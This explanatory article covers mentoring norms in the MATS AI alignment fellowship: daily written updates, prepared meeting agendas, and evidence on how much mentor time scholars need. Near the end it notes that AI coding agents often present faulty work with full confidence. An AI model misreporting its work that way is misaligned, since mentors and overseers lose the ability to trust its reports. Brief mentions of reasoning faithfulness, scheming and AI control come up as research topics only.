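# Scholar-owned projects and frequent short updates in AI alignment mentoring

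## What is mentoring at MATS like, and what does this norm ask?

Some experienced researchers in AI alignment, the field of getting AI systems to do what people intend, expect the junior researchers they mentor to run their own projects. The junior researcher posts short written updates during the week and comes to each meeting with results, a proposal for what to do next and questions. The mentor criticises and advises, but leaves the junior researcher to manage the work day to day.

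The arrangement is easiest to see in MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers.

### The fellowship

MATS has run since late 2021. Its main programme is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, mostly in Berkeley, California, with a smaller group in London. Mentors tend to call the junior researchers scholars, though MATS now calls them "fellows". The summer 2026 cohort, which ran from June to August, was the largest MATS had planned up to then, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. MATS then ran its first autumn cohort, which lasted ten weeks and finished on 4 December, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. By August 2026 MATS counted 631 alumni.

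Every scholar joins a stream, which is one mentor or a group of mentors with their own research area and way of working. Some streams study the internals of language models, while others work on cybersecurity, government policy or defences against engineered diseases. Applicants don't need previous experience in AI safety, so a stream may include both someone on their first research project and someone with several papers.

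Scholars in the winter 2027 cohort will get $6,400 a month, housing and meals, and, in technical streams, up to $16,000 a month for computing. Money for experiments probably limits them less than it limits most students, so their mentor's time is the scarce resource.

MATS traditionally asks scholars for a written research plan about halfway through and a symposium presentation at the end, after which they can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In a guide for applicants, MATS (2026) reported that about three quarters of scholars go on to the extension, and that it accounts for roughly 60 percent of scholars' total time in the programme. MATS expects "high autonomy" from scholars by the extension, so the first three months partly prepare them for a longer period of work with less steering.

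### Who does what

The scholar does the reading, the coding, the experiments and most of the writing. The mentor, who usually has a research job elsewhere, helps choose the direction and criticises the results. There are a hundred mentors for 120 scholars, but the load is uneven. Some projects have two or more mentors, and some mentors take eight scholars at once.

MATS tells applicants to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent messages on Slack. It says the amount of support varies by mentor and project. MATS also asks for 40 hours of work a week, so a scholar who gets the minimum for 12 weeks spends 12 of 480 hours with their mentor.

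A MATS staff member who worked in the London office gives a lower figure. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, they wrote that scholar and mentor meet weekly for 30 minutes by default, and discuss only the past week's research and the next week's tasks. This is one person's account and may describe London better than Berkeley, but other streams' descriptions also mention half-hour meetings. Two biosecurity streams in the autumn 2026 cohort offered a single weekly meeting of 30 to 60 minutes. Alex Turner, whose stream is called Team Shard, advertises weekly meetings of about 45 minutes as an improvement on "a half-hour call with a remote mentor once a week".

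Scholars in other streams get more time with their mentors. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, two or three hours a week with a mentor is "not uncommon". Some mentors hold their weekly meeting with a group, so scholars don't always have the hour to themselves. An hour a week seems the fairest single figure for the programme, though half an hour is a real possibility.

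The third person in the arrangement is the research manager, a member of MATS staff who looks after the scholar's progress without directing the research. MATS's job advertisement, *Research Manager* (2026), lists duties that include giving scholars structure and accountability, making sure that a project has a workable plan, and clearing "blockers", the usual term for anything that stops or slows the work. Research managers meet most of their scholars and mentors every week.

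Cameron Holmes, who held the job in London in 2025, described it in more detail in *About my Job*. Holmes met each scholar one-on-one for about half an hour a week. They went over progress and well-being, discussed planned experiments and set goals for the following week. They also prepared for the scholar's meeting with the mentor by working out what the scholar was unsure of and what help to ask for. The mentor gave most of the research guidance, and Holmes found that deep technical knowledge of a project was often unnecessary and that asking a scholar about priorities and doubts could be enough.

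Holmes was mostly describing the extension phase, and says that with some scholars the relationship was little more than a weekly progress check. Still, a scholar whose mentor offers half an hour may have as much scheduled time with the research manager as with the mentor. Anyone who copies the mentoring style outside MATS, without a research manager, therefore provides only part of the support that MATS scholars get.

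### Perez and Nanda

Two MATS mentors have set out in public what they expect from the people they supervise.

Ethan Perez works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and has mentored scholars in MATS and in Astra, another fellowship. In February 2024 he collected the advice he had been giving collaborators in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, and he has since added material from later work. Most of the document is about running experiments on language models quickly. A late section sets out his default norms for the projects he supervises outside Anthropic. It contains the most specific requests, which are a short update after each full day of work and a prepared agenda for the weekly meeting.

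Perez's advice is for highly experimental work on language models, and he explicitly excludes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He wrote the norms with junior collaborators in mind. Someone with two or more papers as first or joint first author is free to work more independently, and for senior people Perez is content with a weekly meeting and the occasional message.

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. The team tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, an area that Perez sets aside. According to MATS, Nanda has worked with about 60 of its scholars. His advice is spread over several texts. His 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, explains what he thinks a supervisor is for. He also gave advice in a long interview in September 2025 with 80,000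 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

Nanda's scholars work on projects in pairs, and each pair gets an hour and a half with him a week and some help on Slack. They must first do a good deal of unsupervised work. In the 2025 round, applicants spent about 12 hours on a research problem they chose. The best 32 or so went on to a five-week online phase, which Nanda described as "very self-driven and unstructured", and about eight of those joined him for the main programme. He told 80,000 Hours that he tries to select people who can already do fairly well on their own.

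Perez and Nanda overlap but ask for different things. Perez is the one who asks for a daily written update and lists what to bring to a meeting. Nanda emphasizes independence, and he puts much of his effort into finding people who have it before the fellowship starts. If his scholars do well, his selection may therefore deserve as much of the credit as his way of running meetings.

### What a scholar can own

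People who recommend this style say the scholar should "own" the project or its agenda. Ownership covers at least three powers, and a scholar can have one without the others.

Suppose a scholar is studying whether the reasoning a language model writes out is the reasoning that produces its answer. The scholar controls the meeting's agenda if they can decide to spend this week's meeting on a puzzling graph instead of the draft introduction. They control the next experiments if they can decide on Wednesday, without asking anyone, to repeat the experiment on a smaller model to see whether the odd result survives. Whoever decided that written reasoning was worth three months of work controlled the research question.

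Perez almost always lets the people running the experiments decide what to present and discuss in the meeting, because they know best what needs discussion. He sometimes brings questions of his own, but not by default.

He hopes for nearly as much with the next experiments. He describes a strong collaborator as someone who picks good next steps between meetings and arrives with a ranked list of proposals for the coming week. Ideally the proposals are better than his own would have been, and he has little to do except approve them. He presents this as a target to grow into, and says most people could reach a good standard with 6 to 18 months of trying, which is longer than the main programme.

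Mentors often have a larger role in choosing the research question. When a collaborator is new to research and Perez has defined the project, he writes, "I'm often the person doing the direction setting". He advises junior researchers to accept a senior colleague's guidance on the general direction and to explore within it, for example by working out which methods look most promising. Nanda also says that a supervisor can help with choosing a good problem, since the judgement it takes is slow to acquire. According to MATS, scholars and mentors develop research directions together, and scholars become more independent as the programme goes on.

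A scholar who "owns the project" may therefore control Tuesday's meeting but not the topic. An argument for giving the scholar one kind of control may not support another. The scholar knows the latest results best, which is a good reason to let them run the meeting. It is a much weaker reason to let a newcomer choose the research question, because that choice depends on knowing the field.

### An older custom, and a default

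University students were getting similar advice before MATS existed. In June 2021 a research laboratory at Duke University posted *How to have productive meetings with busy mentors* (Benjamin, Jones and Seethapathi, 2021), a list of tips for new graduate students. One tip is "Plan to lead the agenda". Students should set aside time the day before to prepare, and bring an agenda or slides. They should open with the basics of the project, since a mentor with many projects may have forgotten them. They should also keep line-by-line editing out of the meeting, because shared time is precious.

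Perez gives almost the same instructions, including the slides and the reminder of background, but for slightly different reasons. Perez stresses that the person doing the work has the most context. Benjamin and colleagues say that too, but they also worry about power. Without a prepared agenda, the conversation tends to follow the senior person, who may then never hear enough of the student's thinking to know what the student needs to be told. On this view, an agenda helps the student as well as protecting the mentor's time.

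The Duke list does not include a daily update. It suggests setting the next meeting during the current one, and if nothing pressing needs follow-up, it accepts a gap of anywhere from one week to ten or more. A doctoral student with years ahead can manage with gaps that long. For a scholar with 12 weeks, a ten-week gap would be most of the fellowship, and even one week spent on the wrong experiment is a noticeable loss. So the prepared meeting looks like ordinary good practice in universities, while the frequent written update seems to be an adaptation to short projects and fast experiments.

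MATS doesn't require any of this. It asks everyone for a research plan and a final presentation, and tells them how much contact to expect, but it calls its mentorship "intentionally varied" and leaves working habits to the streams. At least one other mentor shares Perez's approach. The mentor of a summer 2026 stream on AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they turn out to be untrustworthy) also called daily updates on Slack "very useful", and set aside the weekly hour for the scholar's research log and broader guidance. Other streams that summer promised a weekly meeting and prompt replies to questions but didn't mention daily reports. It is hard to tell from such descriptions how many of the hundred mentors follow the full pattern.

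Perez calls his norms "reasonable defaults", suited especially to people who are not sure how to organise a project, and invites anyone on the team to propose another arrangement. He writes that it is "not a huge deal" if a scholar would rather not post the daily updates.

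## What does a scholar write between meetings and bring to them?

Scholars who post updates put them in a shared project Slack channel. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez asks collaborators to send every project message there, so that they all know what the others are working on. Direct messages are for anything urgent or private.

### The daily update

The daily update that Perez asks for has three parts:

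- Last: what the scholar worked on, and how it went.
- Next: what they plan to work on next.
- Blockers: whatever is slowing them down, including any fear, uncertainty or doubt.

Blockers, in Perez's sense, include doubts about the experiment itself. A scholar who suspects that an experiment is pointless should write that down, even if the code runs perfectly.

Software teams often go through much the same list aloud in a short daily meeting called a "stand-up", and some alignment projects use both stand-ups and written updates. John Hughes, a former MATS scholar who works with Perez, wrote most of *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025), a guide to running experiments quickly. It says that their projects often have a daily stand-up for close collaborators, and that Perez's group of scholars also has a Slack channel for daily updates. According to MATS's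 *Summer 2026*, some projects in the large stream that Perez helps to mentor hold stand-ups without the mentors. A mentor who wants to follow those projects day to day has to rely on what the scholars write.

Perez also wants updates to include enough background for a reader who has forgotten the experiment. He is involved in many projects and often forgets the details, and other people in the channel may have missed the conversation where it came up. If the scholar leaves out one or two facts about how they ran the experiment, the result can be impossible to interpret, and half a day or more may pass before he sees the correction. He asks scholars to tag him in any message that might interest him or that they want his opinion on.

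Good notes reduce how much a scholar has to write to give the full background every day. On many of their projects, Hughes and Perez keep a shared table with a page for each experiment, where the team adds graphs and thoughts as the work goes on. The pages can be messy as long as close collaborators can follow them. A scholar with a page like that can describe the set-up in two sentences and link to the rest.

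Even scholars who take up the daily habit can post less often later in a project if it becomes too much.

### A vague update and a better one

In an invented example, a scholar wants to know whether a language model's written reasoning mentions what led to its answer. They collect 500 multiple-choice questions that two models, one larger and one smaller, both answer correctly. To each question they add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "A professor told me it's B". If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. A third model, the grader, then checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

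On Tuesday evening the scholar posts this:

> Last: Ran the hint experiment. Results are interesting but a bit noisy.
>
> Next: Dig into the results, then try more models.
>
> Blockers: None really.

The mentor can't tell from this whether "noisy" means that the sample is small or that the measurement is broken, and the two problems need different repairs. The mentor also can't tell whether trying more models is a good idea.

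Here is the same day's work again:

> Background: We add a hint for a wrong answer to 500 questions, then check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. Full prompts are on the experiment page.
>
> Last: The larger model took the hinted answer on 200 of 500 questions. The grader found a mention of the hint in 60 of those 200 (30%, plus or minus 6 points). I read 50 of the other 140, and 10 mentioned the hint in different words, so the true figure may be nearer 44%.
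>
> Next: I plan to rewrite the grader's instructions and test the grader on 100 answers that I label by hand (half a day). Then I'll run the smaller model.
>
> Blockers: I'm not sure about the order. I could run the smaller model now and correct both sets of results later. Unless someone objects by 10 tomorrow, I'll fix the grader first.

This version might take ten minutes to write. Someone who has never heard of the experiment can follow it, and the mentor can specifically disagree with the order of the two jobs. The deadline in the last line is not part of Perez's format, but it suits a mentor who, like Perez, doesn't always reply, because the scholar can carry on without a reply.

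### Extra calls

For problems too big or too awkward to raise in a channel the whole team reads, Perez gives collaborators a link to his calendar and invites them to book a call whenever one would help. He finds that people usually book too few. One of his Astra fellows agreed in a comment under the post, writing that collaborators underrate how much it helps to tell Perez more than seems necessary.

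He also asks each collaborator to book a one-to-one every four weeks, even if there is nothing to discuss. The regular project meeting often includes several people, and a private conversation without an agenda gives collaborators a chance to mention problems they wouldn't raise in front of a group. The scholar in the example doesn't need a call about the grader, but if they began to doubt the whole project or struggled to work with a teammate, the one-to-one would be a good time to say so.

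Perez suggests that people who work on a project full-time also meet their other collaborators at least once a week without him. He says this isn't strictly necessary.

### The weekly meeting

For the weekly meeting, Perez asks for slides that hold all the plots, tables and text the scholar wants to discuss. He finds slides easier to follow than talk alone or a long document, though he admits that supervisors differ on this and accepts a document from people who prefer one. The scholar should bring:

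- concrete results, so that people have something to look at and can notice what the scholar missed
- a list of proposed next steps, in order of priority
- a list of questions on which they want other people's views
- a rough time for each item.

Perez wants scholars to list next steps even when they are unsure what to do, because the other people at the meeting find it easier to rank options than to come up with them, especially since they know the project less well. A mentor who reads the list may notice at once that one option failed on another project, or that the second makes no sense until the first is done. To write the list, the mentor would first have to absorb a week of results. Scholars also get practice in choosing experiments and feedback on their choices.

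People may discuss only the four options on the slide and not think of a fifth. The list of questions somewhat reduces this risk, particularly if one question is what the scholar has overlooked.

Perez wants a time for each item because people in meetings tend to spend too long on the first one, when there seems to be plenty of time. His alternative is to start with the most important item.

*Tips On Empirical Research Slides*, by former scholars James Chua and Hughes, recommends opening with a reminder of what the last meeting decided and whether the experiments worked. The mentor will look for flaws and extensions if they worked, or help find out why if they failed. Next comes an agenda with the number of slides and minutes for each part. Results that don't deserve meeting time go into backup slides at the end, in case the mentor asks about them. The scholar keeps a single deck for the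 whole project and adds the newest slides at the front.

Chua and Hughes also want the exact prompt and error bars next to each result, so that people at the meeting can criticise the experiment as well as the conclusion. For a proportion *p* measured on *N* examples, they use the standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), and multiply it by 1.96 to get a 95 percent confidence interval. In the invented update, *p* is 0.30 and *N* is 200, so the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points and the interval is plus or minus 6. They warn that the formula leaves out other sources of error, such as the wording of the prompt. In the example, the scholar read the answers and found that the grader's mistakes had moved the estimate by 14 points, more than twice the error bar.

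Preparation can take a lot of time. Perez estimates five or ten minutes to think through an agenda, and up to an hour if there is a lot to explain or plot. Chua at first spent one or two days a week on slides, and later cut this to half a day. He thought the time was well spent because making the slides showed him where he needed more samples or had left out a control. A commenter under the post disagreed, and advised against spending an hour to save the audience five minutes. Rough slides seem better for a scholar with 12 weeks, since Chua benefited from checking the evidence, which doesn't require polished charts.

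In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), a scholar from Turner's stream reports that they and a teammate largely followed this advice. They had just under an hour each Thursday to present the week's experiments, discuss them and plan the next week. The scholar found the single deck and an appendix of sample prompts and training data easy to adopt and well worth it.

### The meeting plan

By Friday the invented scholar has posted four updates, and most of the meeting plan comes from them. On Wednesday the scholar fixed the grader, which now finds a mention of the hint in 90 of the larger model's 200 answers. On Thursday they ran the smaller model. It chose the hinted answer 250 times, and its reasoning mentioned the hint in 160 of those. But the scholar read 40 of the 160 and found that in 18, the hint appeared only where the model repeated the question before it began reasoning.

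The plan for a one-hour meeting fits on a page:

| Minutes | Item | What the scholar brings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Reminder | The research question, the hint method, and last week's decision to compare two models |
| 15 | Results | A chart with two bars: the larger model mentions the hint in 45% of cases (±7 points), the smaller one in 64% (±6). Six sample answers, three of which only repeat the question |
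| 15 | Main question | Does repeating the hint count as mentioning it? If not, the smaller model's figure falls to about 35% |
| 17 | Proposed next steps, in order | 1. Check 40 of the larger model's mentions for the same repetition (two hours). 2. Make the grader count repetition separately, and rerun it on both models (one day). 3. Try a different kind of hint (one day). 4. Add another model (half a day) |
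| 5 | Smaller questions | Has anyone published a way to separate the two kinds of mention? Is there money for another model? |
| 5 | Spare | |

The main question comes before the next steps because the answer affects their order. If repetition counts, the first two steps matter much less. "Try more models" was near the top of the list in Tuesday's vague update and is now last, because results from another model would have the same flaw.

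### Predicting the mentor's answers

Nanda's advice is more about what the scholar should learn from a meeting. His call for applicants does not ask for daily updates. He shared the guide by Hughes and Perez with his scholars, but commented that not all of it applies to interpretability, where experiments are often a few minutes or even seconds apart. A scholar who runs dozens of small experiments in a day would have to leave most of them out of an update.

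Nanda recommends keeping a research log in *My Research Process* (2025). He advises researchers to record what they did and ask why it worked or failed, and in particular whether the cause was luck, execution or a bad decision. The scholar from Turner's stream mildly regretted not keeping a log of mistakes. They repeated some errors when setting up experiments, each time sure they wouldn't do so again, and had to rerun work that was otherwise sound.

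The log is one way to build what Nanda calls research taste, the judgement that guides open-ended decisions such as which odd result to pursue. Taste is slow to learn because a researcher gets little feedback on it. An experiment may give an answer in hours, but it can take months to find out whether a project was a good idea. A mentor's opinion comes much sooner, and Nanda compares it to "supervised data", the examples with correct answers that engineers use to train a model.

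Nanda therefore suggests an exercise for getting more out of each opinion:

1. Before asking the mentor a question, predict the answer and the reasoning behind it. Writing the prediction down makes it harder to misremember.
2. Ask the question and compare.
3. If the answer is a surprise, find out what the mentor knew or considered that you didn't.
4. Repeat the mentor's reasoning in your own words, and ask what you have missed.

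Nanda calls the last step one of his most effective ways of learning from people. Perez has a similar aim but doesn't set out an exercise. He writes that the main part of learning from a mentor is building a good mental model of what they would say about results and next steps.

Suppose the invented scholar predicts that the mentor won't count repetition, because copying out the question isn't an admission. The mentor instead wants to report both figures, because someone checking the model's reasoning for signs of trouble would still notice a repeated hint. The scholar was thinking about what the model discloses, while the mentor was thinking about who would read its reasoning. If the mentor had only approved a plan to report both figures, the scholar might not have noticed this difference.

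A scholar who gets good at this has learned to predict one mentor, who may be wrong. Nanda says experienced researchers' intuitions are often excellent but not flawless, so it makes sense to log the mentor's predictions about experiments too and check them against the results.

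## Can short updates make an hour of mentor time a week enough?

Mentoring takes time that experienced alignment researchers could spend on their own work. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that for 95 percent of mentors, taking on one more scholar would have meant less progress on their own projects. Anyone who defends the weekly hour therefore has to explain how most of what a scholar needs from a mentor can fit into it.

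### Why judgement is cheap to lend

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that scholars spend most of their week writing code. They usually find out within minutes or hours whether the code works, so they can improve at coding without much help, but they develop research taste much more slowly.

A mentor who already has good research taste can apply it quickly. They may need only a minute to point out a duller explanation for an exciting result, or to say which of three directions is worth spending the next month on. Nanda doesn't have time to write his scholars' code, but giving them this kind of advice takes him little time.

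Nanda takes on eight scholars about every six months and meets each of the four pairs for 90 minutes a week, which takes six hours. If each scholar works 40 hours a week, the eight work 320 hours in total, or about 53 for each hour of mentor time. Pairing helps a lot because each scholar gets 90 minutes of discussion but takes up only 45 minutes of Nanda's time. His real load was heavier at the time of the interview, when he had about 16 scholars because he isn't very good at getting people to move on. If all eight pairs kept their slot, he would spend 12 hours a week in meetings.

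Nanda seems right that giving an opinion takes little time, but only once the scholar has reduced a week of work to a few options. The argument also applies mainly to scholars who already make decent decisions, since a weekly meeting may come several days too late to correct a bad decision.

### Catching a wrong turn before the next meeting

Perez wants updates because they give him more chances to step in. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he explains that he may notice someone is spending time on the wrong thing or is more stuck than he expected. Without updates, he can save them time mainly in the weekly meeting. He also expects good scholars to have more results than they can cover in that meeting, even if it lasts an hour, so they have to pick the ones that matter most for the next decision. The mentor may never hear about the other results unless the scholar writes them down.

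Suppose a scholar works five eight-hour days a week and meets their mentor first thing on Monday. Right after the meeting, they make a mistake, such as running a new model through a broken grader. If the mentor finds out at the next meeting, the scholar has lost about 40 hours of work. If the scholar posts an update on Monday evening and the mentor objects before Tuesday morning, the scholar loses 8 hours. But Perez warns that he may miss messages or take one to seven days to reply. If a reply takes seven days, the next meeting comes first, so the update saves no time.

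A wrong turn on Thursday does less damage, because the meeting is closer. The last column of this table averages over wrong turns that begin on each of the five days:

| When the mentor's reply arrives | Hours lost if the wrong turn comes right after the meeting | Average hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| No update, so at the next meeting | 40 | 24 |
| Before the next working day | 8 | 8 |
| After two working days | 16 | 14 |
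| After three working days | 24 | 19 |
| After a full week | 40 | 24 |

Most of the benefit of short updates depends on getting a reply within a day or two, which some mentors promise. For example, a New York University team in the winter 2023–24 cohort offered each project an hour a week and said it typically answered Slack messages within 48 hours.

If a daily update takes ten minutes to write, a scholar spends 50 minutes a week on updates. A mentor who catches a wrong turn by the next morning saves 16 hours on average, about as much time as the scholar spends writing updates in 19 weeks. A mentor who takes three working days saves about 5 hours, or about six weeks of updates. Over a 12-week fellowship, the slower mentor would have to catch two wrong turns per scholar to save as much time as the updates take to write. If eight scholars post every working day, the mentor also spends 40 minutes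 a week reading, at a minute per update.

This calculation gives a high estimate of the time updates save, because it assumes that the mentor can spot the mistake from a few lines, that the scholar wouldn't have noticed it alone, and that the scholar learned nothing from the lost hours. Perez counts a failed experiment as a win if the scholar learned from it. Updates probably work best for catching poor priorities, because the scholar writes down what they plan to do next. They help much less with a bug that nobody has noticed.

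Frequent correction can also slow a project down. *Doctoral level research and training capacity in the social determinants of health*, a survey of institutions in India, China, Oman and Vietnam, quotes a student whose supervisor wanted to see her every day. Each meeting brought changes, sometimes after she had already done a lot of the work, and she found it hard to make progress. A mentor who comments on every update could cause the same problem, so it may be better to reply only when something needs to change.

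### When nobody replies

Perez finds updates useful even when he doesn't answer them. He can skim them to see who needs help and whether people are working on what matters most. A mentor who has read the week's updates also doesn't need to spend the meeting hearing what happened.

Two scholars' comments in the winter 2023–24 retrospective illustrate how much it matters whether a mentor reads and responds to updates between meetings. One, who worked remotely, had a weekly meeting of 20 to 30 minutes in the last few weeks and spent most of it reporting what they had done. They got almost no help with the project on Slack and rated mentorship a small part of the value of MATS. The other, whose mentor read their updates daily and sent ideas several times a week, called mentorship the most valuable part.

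Perez also encourages everyone on a project to look at the updates and comment, and a teammate at the next desk is more likely than he is to reply by morning.

Scholars can also benefit from writing an update that nobody reads. Nanda recommends that researchers ask themselves every day or two whether they have learned anything, and consider changing tools if they haven't. Writing an update is a natural time to ask this, though scholars could do it just as well in a private notebook, without posting anything.

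Treating a mentor's silence as approval is risky because the mentor may not have read the update. It is safer for the scholar to tag the mentor or book a call before committing substantial time or resources.

### What MATS scholars and mentors reported

The 63 scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38 percent said it was the most valuable part of the programme. We can't learn much from these ratings about whether an hour a week is enough, because scholars reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and an average of three, communicating with them. There was also no comparison group with more or less contact.

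MATS came closer to testing written reports in a pilot with Perez in autumn 2023. Every week, a staff member met each of Perez's scholars and asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, whether they needed more compute, and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then condensed the answers into a weekly report for him. Perez said the notes added "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins" and wished they had started sooner. His account is good testimony that a short report can replace some mentor time, but it comes from one mentor, and the reports were weekly summaries by someone who had just talked to the scholar.

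MATS made this kind of research management its main form of scholar support the following winter. At the end, the median scholar estimated that it had given them 10 extra productive hours over the ten weeks, and the median mentor estimated 4. The averages were 21 and 8.9 hours. When MATS also asked for a percentage, the median scholar said they had accomplished 10 percent more. Ten hours is only 2.5 percent of ten 40-hour weeks, so the two answers don't fit together well and look like rough guesses. Research managers also did much more than write reports, including settling disputes and setting up cloud computing, so the estimates don't show how many of the hours came from better-informed mentors.

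Newer figures don't show whether short updates make an hour a week enough. In January 2026 MATS reported an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest programme, but that rating covers the whole experience, so it can't be compared with the 8.1 for mentorship. MATS also surveyed alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to answer. The analysis also doesn't separate people who posted updates from people who didn't.

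### Nanda's results and his selection

Nanda says all his recent scholars have published their MATS paper as joint first authors at a leading machine learning conference, which is an impressive result for six hours a week of mentor time.

But he chooses these scholars carefully. The online phase that narrows about 32 candidates to eight ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and he bases his decision largely on how the sprint went. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced a phase of the same length and size for the next round. By the time the weekly meetings begin, the scholars have shown that they can do research with little supervision.

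Five of the eight scholars in one cohort had done very little interpretability before, so he doesn't simply pick experienced people. But he also helped eight to ten people who missed that cohort's final cut write papers based on their sprint projects. If many of the people he turns away can publish too, the 32 were probably a strong group to begin with. His scholars also often use an extension of 3 to 12 months to finish their papers, so a published paper may reflect six months or more of supervision.

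Nanda's record shows that an hour and a half a week can be enough for a pair of carefully chosen scholars. Measuring how much the meetings contributed would require giving similar scholars different amounts of mentor time.

### Meeting frequency in doctoral research

*How does supervisor support shape PhD students' learning experience?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 3,785 PhD students in 107 countries. About half had less than an hour a week alone with their supervisor. Compared with them, students with one to three hours rated their satisfaction with their PhD 0.48 points higher, and students with more than three hours rated it 0.67 points higher. But when the researchers adjusted for students' ratings of the relationship, the research guidance and the career guidance, these differences shrank to 0.03 and 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

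The results are compatible with an hour of good guidance being enough, but they don't establish it. Longer meetings may improve the guidance, in which case adjusting for its quality hides part of the benefit of time. Students who are happy with their PhD may also rate everything about their supervisor more generously.

*Mentoring practices that predict doctoral student outcomes in a biological sciences cohort* similarly reports that students whose advisers gave useful feedback felt better prepared for their careers and more often found their research meaningful. One statement students rated was that meetings helped them set and achieve goals, which is roughly what a prepared agenda is for.

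Shibayama and Kobayashi (2017), in *Impact of Ph.D. training*, analysed a Japanese survey of 5,052 people, taken about a year and a half after they finished their doctoral programmes. Those whose official supervisor had instructed them more often were more likely to have earned the degree on time and were more satisfied with their training, but they hadn't clearly published more. At less prestigious universities, frequent supervision was associated with fewer papers, probably because struggling students needed more of it. MATS mentors may also give extra time to struggling scholars, which would make a simple comparison of meeting hours misleading.

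Neither these studies nor the MATS surveys compare students who send regular updates with students who don't. The results also may not carry over to a 12-week project, because a doctoral student has years to recover from a bad month. The case for daily updates rests on Perez's experience and on arithmetic like that in the table above.

### Errors that a summary hides

A mentor who sees only summaries can miss a mistake in the work underneath. Nanda admits that he often doesn't read his scholars' code: "I just hope it's not full of bugs". This isn't unusual. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report that about half the scholars in MATS's summer 2023 programme said their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project.

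A mentor can still catch some errors without opening the code, by recognizing that a number is implausibly high or asking for a control that would expose the bug. But in the invented hint experiment, nothing about the first result looked wrong, and the scholar found the grader's mistakes only by reading the answers. A mentor with an hour a week has little time to do that, so somebody else has to. In Nanda's arrangement, the other member of the pair is the obvious choice. A scholar who works alone could ask a colleague to read the code behind the main result before the meeting.

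Scholars may also leave things out on purpose. Mentors help decide who continues after the main programme, and Rocket, Gil and colleagues warn that this can discourage scholars from revealing problems. A scholar may readily report a crashed job but not admit to having been lost for a week. Perez asks scholars to include this kind of doubt in the daily update, but those who most need to may be the least willing.

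### Who should write the report?

This is one reason to have a research manager write to the mentor as well. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, one mentor liked getting updates from someone else as a check on anything the scholar didn't say directly. Another learned from the updates about small problems and dissatisfaction in time to deal with them at the next meeting, and thought they would otherwise have noticed them much later or not at all.

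A reader of the retrospective worried that scholars would miss useful practice if research managers wrote the reports, and suggested that managers gradually shift over the summer to helping scholars write their own. Keeping a mentor well informed is part of "managing up", or working well with the people who supervise you, which the reader considered one of the most important soft skills for research.

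MATS replied that managing up matters, but that scholars have very little time in a ten-week programme. If a research manager takes over the reports, scholars can spend more time on research, which is harder to learn elsewhere. The person replying thought that a workshop near the end, or the extension, would be a better place to teach the skill. Someone who had written reports for Perez added that they used to have scholars edit the reports before sending them.

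Having a research manager write a scholar's ten-minute daily update would save little time, because the manager would have to ask the scholar what they did, which would take about as long. The case for having the manager write is stronger for a weekly report on how the whole project is going, especially if the scholar finds part of it awkward to say. Scholars can use both kinds of report, and those without a research manager could raise the awkward part in the private one-to-one.

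### When agents do the coding

Nanda's argument depends on coding taking up most of a scholar's week. AI coding agents, which write and run programs from written instructions, are changing that. A scholar who used to bring five results to a meeting might now bring 50, which would leave 72 seconds for each in an hour-long meeting. The scholar also has to decide what to try next much more often, and they need a mentor's taste most for these decisions.

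The agents may not need that taste for every kind of problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to reduce a known fault in a model, such as deception, without making the model less capable. The agents did no better when they started from experienced researchers' ideas, and their best method beat those ideas. For problems like these, a mentor's suggestions about direction may be worth much less than Nanda supposes.

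But those agents could measure their progress on benchmarks, while Nanda is mostly talking about decisions where feedback is slow. AI as Normal Technology describes a test with more open-ended problems. Researchers who had written two unpublished AI papers supplied their main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The researchers reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and agents are improving quickly, but the contrast suggests that a mentor's judgement now matters most when nobody can easily score the answer.

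Agents also make it harder to trust a summary. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes case studies where agents completed well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether the science was right, and often presented faulty work with full confidence. If a scholar copies an agent's account into the daily update, the mentor may be reading about work the scholar hasn't checked.

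Agents also change how much time a scholar loses to mistakes. An agent might finish a week's worth of mistaken experiments in an afternoon, so each mistake wastes less of the scholar's time. But if a mentor replies on Thursday to an update posted on Monday, the scholar can make several more mistakes in between. It would help to post two results that the scholar has checked by hand, explain how they checked them, and leave the other 20 on the experiment page.

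## How much of the project does the scholar decide?

How much a scholar decides depends largely on the stream they join. In many of the 2026 stream descriptions that MATS publishes for applicants, the mentors explain who will choose the project.

### Assigned topics and open ones

The mentors of an autumn 2026 stream on cybersecurity benchmarks told applicants: "We will assign the project direction; scholars will have significant tactical freedom." Other mentors offered a list of topics or left the choice fairly open. This table compares five streams from that cohort, using the general programme page from MATS and a separate page where MATS describes the streams that run experiments on models:

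| Stream | Where the topic comes from | What the scholar controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity benchmarks | The mentors assign it | Tactics |
| Monitoring and safety tests, with a Google DeepMind mentor | The mentor's list; scholars shouldn't expect to work on their own idea | Experiments and low-level details, in a team of two or three |
| Anthropic | Pitches from mentors, and sometimes from scholars | Which projects to try and which to ask for |
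| AI systems that scheme against people, with another Google DeepMind mentor | About five proposals from the mentor, or a good one from the scholar | Nearly everything; the mentor gives advice |
| AI and biosecurity | The scholar, if the mentor agrees | The technical work |

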